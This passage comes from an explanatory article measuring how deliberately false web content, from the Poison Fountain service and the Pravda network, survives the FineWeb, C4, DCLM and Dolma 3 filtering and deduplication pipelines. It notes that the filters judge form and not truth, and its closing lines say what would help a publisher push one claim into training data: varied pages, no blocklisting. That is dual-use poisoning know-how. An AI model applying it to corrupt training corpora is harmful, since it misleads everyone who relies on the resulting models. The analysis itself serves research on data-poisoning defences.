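The first row is low mainly because only 28.1% of the sampled web pages were in English, and all three pipelines discard the rest. Of the pages that passed the language check, FineWeb kept 33.2% and C4 kept 46.8%. These rates are a fairer baseline for Poison Fountain's prose, which FineWeb kept less often than ordinary English pages and C4 kept slightly more often.

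Three people checked 322 of Poison Fountain's documents by hand and found errors in 68%. One document was a baseball report about the Fort Worth Astros, a team that doesn't exist. The pipelines removed many of these documents, but they could not detect the errors. Most of Poison Fountain's prose looks like software documentation, and the FineWeb rule that removed most of it removed genuine documentation even more often. Of 158 hand-checked prose documents, FineWeb's pipeline kept 27, and 23 of those (85%) contained errors, compared with 70% before filtering. The sample is too small to show that the filter favors false text, but in this sample filtering did not lower the share of documents with errors.

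The results for program code were starker. A code pipeline kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's files and 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub, a code-sharing site. About two-thirds of the Poison Fountain files had defects before filtering, and about the same share of those that remained had defects afterward. These results assume that somebody uploads the files to GitHub, because the pipeline doesn't collect code from web pages.

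Classifiers trained to recognise quality did no better. DCLM's classifier, tested on its own, put 42.6% of Poison Fountain's prose above its cutoff, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl. In the most extreme case, the blogger's trap, 69% of 55 meaningless documents passed FineWeb's pipeline, about twice the rate for ordinary English pages. The researchers traced this to the form of the pages.

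So the filters measure form and not truth, as their developers designed them to do.

The measurements don't show that Poison Fountain is changing any model's answers, and Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on its output. The service writes new errors for every request, and each error the researchers confirmed appeared only once across 2,000 documents. Thousands of such pages would therefore add thousands of unrelated mistakes to a training corpus, more like the conflicting claims of rival casinos than a campaign repeating one claim.

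### A publisher who owns the site

Someone who publishes on their own site can ignore the first factor in the formula, and once the pages are in the archive, the only remaining steps are extraction and filtering. For example, DFRLab counted roughly 40,000 archived English pages from the Pravda network.

| Rate | Pages that would remain from 40,000 |
|---|---|
| DCLM, ordinary pages (0.2%) | 80 |
| FineWeb, ordinary pages (8.7%) | About 3,500 |
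| FineWeb, English pages only (33.2%) | About 13,300 |

These figures are an illustration, not an estimate of how many Pravda pages any model has read. The bottom row should fit an English-language site best, but no row is a reliable guide to this particular site. The DCLM rate is the least certain. It is based on three or four surviving pages out of 1,904, so the true number could plausibly be from about 20 to 200.

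Repeated pages would lower all three figures, because deduplication removes the extra copies. Common Crawl often stores the same page several times, and the 179 copies from the blogger's trap amounted to only 55 distinct documents. Zhang and colleagues' sample of ordinary pages came from 1,865 sites, so it contained very few duplicates. Duplicates are common in a whole corpus, according to *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the model that the Allen Institute trained on Dolma 3.

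| Stage in building Dolma 3 | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| 104 Common Crawl crawls, up to the end of 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| After rules, blocklists and the language check | 38.8 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near-copies and repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Documents used in the final mix | 3.15 billion |

Three-quarters of the documents that passed the rules were copies or near-copies. If Pravda's pages were as repetitive as the rest of the web, about 3,300 of the 13,300 would remain. The real number is probably lower, because the network runs the same article on many sites. The pipeline also cuts repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, roughly 80 words, out of otherwise different documents, so text that the network copied from RT or TASS might survive only on another site.

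The final mix contained 1.25% of the original documents, a rate that would leave 500 of the 40,000. But the developers show the model some high-scoring documents more than once, so a page that got in could count several times. Dolma 3 can contain few of Pravda's English pages, because its crawls end in December 2024 and DFRLab found only 37 such pages in the archive in November 2024.

The share of one network's pages that gets through is also likely to be far above or below the average, because filters can drop a whole site at once. Dolma 3's first step drops every address on a blocklist of spam and adult sites. If such a list included news-pravda.com, it would remove all 40,000 pages, but otherwise each page would have the usual chance of getting through.

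No outsider knows how closely the largest AI companies' filters match these rates. At FineWeb's rate for ordinary pages, about 870 of the archived pages from "Reliable Russian News" would have survived filtering. DFRLab could not get Meta's model to reproduce any of them, but that is weak evidence that Meta removed them. DFRLab expects smaller developers and open-model projects to be most exposed, because they depend more on public archives and are less likely to filter them strictly.

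The 250-document threshold from Souly and colleagues is for backdoors, and Pravda's articles contain no trigger, so having 3,500 pages, fourteen times that number, doesn't show that Pravda has enough. At this rate, the 190 or so archived pages for each of the network's false claims would shrink to about 17. A publisher who devoted all 40,000 pages to one claim would be in a much stronger position if the pages differed enough to escape deduplication and nobody put the site on a blocklist.
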